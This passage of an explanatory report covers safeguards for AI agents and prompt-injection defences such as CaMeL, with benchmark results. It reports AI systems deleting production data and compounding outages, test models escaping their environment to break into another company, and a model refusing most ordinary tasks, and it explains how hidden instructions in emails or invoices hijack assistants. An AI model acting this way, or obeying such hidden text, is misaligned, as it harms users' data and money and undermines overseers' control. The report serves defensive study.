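**Delayed deletion** gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API would also take effect only after 48 hours. Crane noticed the loss quickly enough to contact Railway's managers within ten minutes, so the delay alone would have saved the data. Forty-eight hours may still be too short if nobody is watching. Data deleted on a Friday afternoon would be gone by Sunday afternoon, before an office that closes for the weekend reopens. The delay also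 doesn't protect against an agent that overwrites good data with bad, because it applies only to deletions.

**Backups that the agent cannot reach** protect against both deletion and overwriting if they go back far enough. Backups on the same volume as the data protect against a mistake inside the database, but one command can delete the data and every copy, which is a common-cause failure. Keeping backups in a separate account, whose password neither the agent nor its usual tools have, removes that common cause. Railway's disaster backups met that condition, although the employee's answer in April suggests that customers could not rely on them to recover data.

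A backup can also fail without anyone noticing, as the Swedish producers learned. Suppose a backup system silently breaks about once every two years. If staff test it once a year by restoring data from it, and repair it when the test fails, it will be broken about 21% of the times someone needs it. Monthly tests reduce this to about 2%, and daily automatic tests to below 0.1%. The test has to restore real data, because the system may correctly report that a backup has finished even if the files are unusable.

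**Limits on how much one action can change** work like a broker's position limits, but for data. A company might let an agent delete up to 1,000 records an hour and require approval for more. The limit has to count records rather than commands, because the agent at PocketOS deleted production data with a single command. It also needs a daily total, like a bank's limits on payments. The limit works badly for tasks like moving a whole database, which change everything by design and need a person's approval anyway.

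**Trying a change on a small part of the data first** works like a staged release of software. An agent that has to change 10,000 customer records could start with 50, and a separate program could then compare those with what the user asked for. A sample of 50 is plenty to catch a mistake that affects every record, but if the mistake affects one record in 1,000, there is only about a 5% chance that the sample includes an affected record. Staging was supposed to provide this kind of trial at PocketOS, but a test environment is only useful if nothing in it can alter the live system. LeadDev proposes a similar trial for the agent itself, in which the agent first recommends fixes without applying them.

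These barriers also help when someone deliberately misleads the agent with hidden instructions, because they do not depend on why it issued a command.

### Letting agents respond first to an outage

Many software companies keep engineers on call at night to deal with failures. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that AI agents should take over as first responders. Tane believes agents already write most of the code, but companies have hardly changed how they operate it. An agent would investigate each alarm, fix what it could and call a person only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already collected. Tane has founded a company based on this idea.

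There is a strong case for at least letting agents read the alarms. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company uses its own model to check every relevant alert and decide whether to wake an engineer or wait until morning. A program that read the 97 warning emails at Knight Capital might have raised the alarm more than an hour before the losses began. Wrongly letting an engineer sleep can still do damage, so the most serious alarms should also reach a person directly.

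Letting agents make repairs is riskier. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that they will fix many failures, but warns of complicated ones that an agent doesn't recognise as beyond its ability. The agent may try a repair, make things worse and try again. When engineers finally step in, they have to understand the original fault and everything the agent has changed, perhaps while it is still making changes. Hochstein expects this to get harder with better models, because their behaviour will become more complex without becoming more human. As evidence that agents can act in ways nobody expects, Hochstein cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and broke into another company's systems.

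People also make outages worse, as Knight's staff did when they removed the new code. An agent with good records might have avoided that mistake. But Abdelwahab observes that a person who realises they have made a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on.

The choice partly depends on whether a company cares more about total downtime or its worst outage. Suppose it has 100 outages a year, and engineers take an hour to fix each one. An agent fixes 90 of them in five minutes each but makes the other ten harder to fix. Total downtime still falls as long as those ten average less than about nine hours each. A shop might gladly accept that, but a hospital would probably prefer 100 short outages to a single one that lasts all night.

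A company can get much of the benefit with less of the risk by limiting which repairs the agent may make. It could let the agent restart a server or switch to a spare, but not delete data or change permissions. After two failed attempts, a separate program, as simple as the monitors used in runtime assurance, could call an engineer and block the agent from making more changes. The agent could still read the logs and answer questions. The engineer would then have at most two changes to reverse, provided the system had recorded each one where the agent could not edit the record.

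## EchoLeak and hidden instructions to AI assistants

The agent that deleted PocketOS's data acted on its own mistaken idea, but an AI system can also act on an outsider's instructions. In June 2025 security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have allowed a stranger's email to make it reveal a company's confidential data. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an AI system obeys instructions hidden in material it reads.

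### The flaw in Copilot

Copilot works inside Microsoft's office software and answers an employee's questions using the emails and files the employee can open. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), Copilot only had to process the email during its normal work for the attack to succeed. The attacker needed no access to the company's systems, and the employee did not have to click anything.

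The security firm Aim Security discovered EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 ("critical"), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 ("high"). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

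Customers can't easily check such a statement themselves. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. In that case, the data would have left from the provider's servers, so the customer's own monitoring might not have recorded it.

Copilot already had several defences. One program scanned incoming text for prompt injection, another removed some kinds of content from Copilot's answers, and browser settings restricted which websites its interface could contact. These layers might stop most crude attempts, but an attacker can keep looking for a message that gets past all of them.

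### Why a model can't tell data from instructions

Older software had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. A web shop might look up customers by surname and build each database command by pasting in whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types SQL, the language of the database, can then change the command and perhaps read every customer's record.

Programmers solved it with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a fixed command with a blank in it, and sends the surname separately. The database treats whatever goes in the blank as a surname, even if it looks like a command.

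Language models have no such blank. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains that a model receives its instructions and data as one text and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate, the model receives both instructions in the same form. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to ignore instructions in it. This makes the model less likely to obey them, but nothing in its design prevents it from doing so.

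David C therefore doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. SQL injection dates from the 1990s but did not peak until around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. David C fears that companies are now building language models into their products in the same way, and advises them to assume that a model can be fooled and to limit what it can then do.

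### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a firm receives 200 invoices a day by email, and an AI agent reads them, compares them with the firm's orders and pays them from the firm's bank account. Anyone can send the firm an email, so hidden text in an invoice might lead the agent to pay a thief or send out confidential prices.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because an attacker can use the three together to steal data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the third element to any action that changes something, such as a payment. Meta advises that an agent should have at most two of the three within one session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

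| What the firm removes | What the agent can still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Pay invoices that staff have read and entered | Staff read 200 invoices a day |
| Sensitive access | Confirm receipt and ask suppliers for missing details | The agent can't see the orders or use the bank account |
| Outside action | Check invoices and prepare payments | A person has to release every payment |

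The last option probably suits this firm best, but at two minutes per payment it takes a person 6 hours 40 minutes a day. Hidden instructions can still lead the agent to describe a false invoice as correct, so the person releasing the payment needs to see the original order.

A fixed program could release the routine payments instead, but only to accounts already in the firm's supplier register and only for amounts that match an order. If 10 invoices a day failed these checks, a person could review them in 20 minutes. An attacker might then try to change the register, so the agent must not be able to edit it. Staff should also confirm any new account number by calling the supplier on a phone number the firm already has.

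Microsoft offers settings that keep external emails, or emails with a sensitivity label, away from Copilot. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* notes that these settings may make Copilot less useful. For example, an assistant that can't read external email can't summarise a customer's emailed complaint.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets one system have all three elements but keeps them apart inside it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. If an employee asked it to pay this month's invoice from a paper supplier, it would work roughly as follows:

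1. A "privileged" model reads the employee's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the supplier's account number in the register and makes the payment.
2. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its origin and with who may see it.
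4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against fixed rules and refuses the action if it breaks one.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the price list to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the plan has no step that sends email. Parameterised queries work similarly. In both cases, the program is complete before the untrusted text arrives.

Hidden text can still change the values that go into the plan, which is why CaMeL also needs the rules. One rule in *CaMeLoT* blocks a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from an untrusted source. Applied literally, it would block every payment whose amount the agent takes from the invoice. The firm could instead take the amount from its own order and use the invoice only to find that order.

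Untrusted data can also affect which part of the plan runs. If the plan pays overdue invoices immediately and all others at the end of the month, a false date can bring a payment forward, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

CaMeL works best when the user can say in advance what should happen. It works poorly for a request such as "do whatever the supplier asks in this email", because the instructions are in the untrusted text. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before it runs. If the firm requires approval before a certain kind of payment, a plan that omits this step can be rejected before the agent starts work, rather than halfway through.

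### Results with and without CaMeL

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, with attacks hidden in the data. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security in the original evaluation, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Other researchers found that CaMeL reduced task completion much more. In a test that *SecureClaw* (2026) describes, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks (37.5%) with the rules switched on, and attributes this to rules so strict that they make many tasks impossible. The tests used different models and setups, so they don't give a single figure for how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

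At a 77% completion rate, the firm's staff would have to handle 46 of the 200 daily invoices. At 30%, they would have to handle 140, and the agent would hardly be worth having. But invoices are more alike than the benchmark's tasks, so the firm could adjust its rules to them and would probably do better than 30%.

Related designs show a similar trade-off. One policy in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) bans any consequential action once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. Agents completed 33.2% of their tasks under this policy, compared with 62.5% under a looser policy that tracks where each piece of data came from, and 83.7% with only AgentDojo's built-in defence. Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, reduced task completion much less in its developers' tests. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while completion of ordinary tasks fell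 from 79.4% to 76.3%, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. Suppose one agent reads invoices and passes a summary to another that makes payments. The first treats the invoice as data, but the second treats the summary as a request from its user, so a hidden instruction in the summary can influence its plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) with agents that each ran CaMeL correctly. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately. They tested each of five models on 949 attacks in a multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

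| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers had switched off CaMeL's rules, so these results come from separating the plan from the data. Even so, on another set of 112 tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. If this pattern continues, CaMeL will reduce completion rates less as models improve.

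The first column also shows how well each model resists attacks without help, though a low figure does not always mean good judgement. Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out some of the attackers' instructions. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

### How well trained models resist

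The largest public test with results published in 2026 was a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US centre CAISI. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

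These rates may overstate the danger from a single message, because participants could see the agent's previous conversation and knew which action they had to cause. But an attack generally counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it. Participants also did not run out of ideas, since successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts. Gray Swan repeated the competition several times up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

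Developers also publish their own figures. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February results for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) reported the June results for Anthropic's next generation of models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October score, which implies that about 2.9% of attacks succeeded.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Test | Successful attacks |
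|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a screen, one attempt | 17.8% |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a screen, up to 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| March | 13 models | Public competition | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Coding, attacks adapted to the model | 0.41%, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8 |
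| October | GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of instructions hidden in outside material | 2.9% |

The tests differ too much to support a ranking of the companies. The attack success rate for Opus 4.6 alone ranges from 0% to 78.6%, depending on what the agent was doing and how many attempts the attacker had. If the attempts in the screen-based test had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. It took up to 200, so attacks probably almost always failed on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others. A firm therefore needs results for its own kind of task, from tests that allow attackers repeated attempts.

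Even a low success rate can be enough for a patient attacker, because emails cost almost nothing to send. If someone sent one malicious invoice to each of 1,000 firms, a success rate of 0.41% would produce about four thefts, and 2.9% would produce 29.

### Whether training can be enough

The figures partly support the view that training will eventually solve the problem. Between Opus 4.8 and the next generation, the attack success rate in Anthropic's coding test fell by a factor of five, and in June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. Training can also help with tasks that nobody can plan in advance and with attacks that no rule covers. For example, CaMeL's rules can keep a payment from going to the wrong account, but they can't ensure that a summary of a contract is honest.

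The opposing view is that only limits built into the system's design can be relied on. Attackers who adapt their methods have defeated many filters, including some that had blocked every attack in earlier tests. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may simply have been too weak. A rule that allows payments only to registered accounts works even against an attack nobody has thought of, provided the software enforcing it has no bugs and the register is correct.

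For the invoice agent, the second view is more convincing. A model that fails once in 250 attacks is impressive, but the firm does not control how many attacks it receives. The firm can also write the most important rules in a few lines. The case for strict rules is weaker for a research assistant that reads public web pages and cannot send anything out. Its work is hard to plan in advance, and the worst likely result is a bad summary, so strict rules would greatly hinder its work and prevent little harm.

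Training the invoice agent to ignore hidden instructions is still useful because it leaves fewer payments for the rules to block. Staff should investigate blocked payments. As David C points out, attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of refused actions may be the first sign of one.
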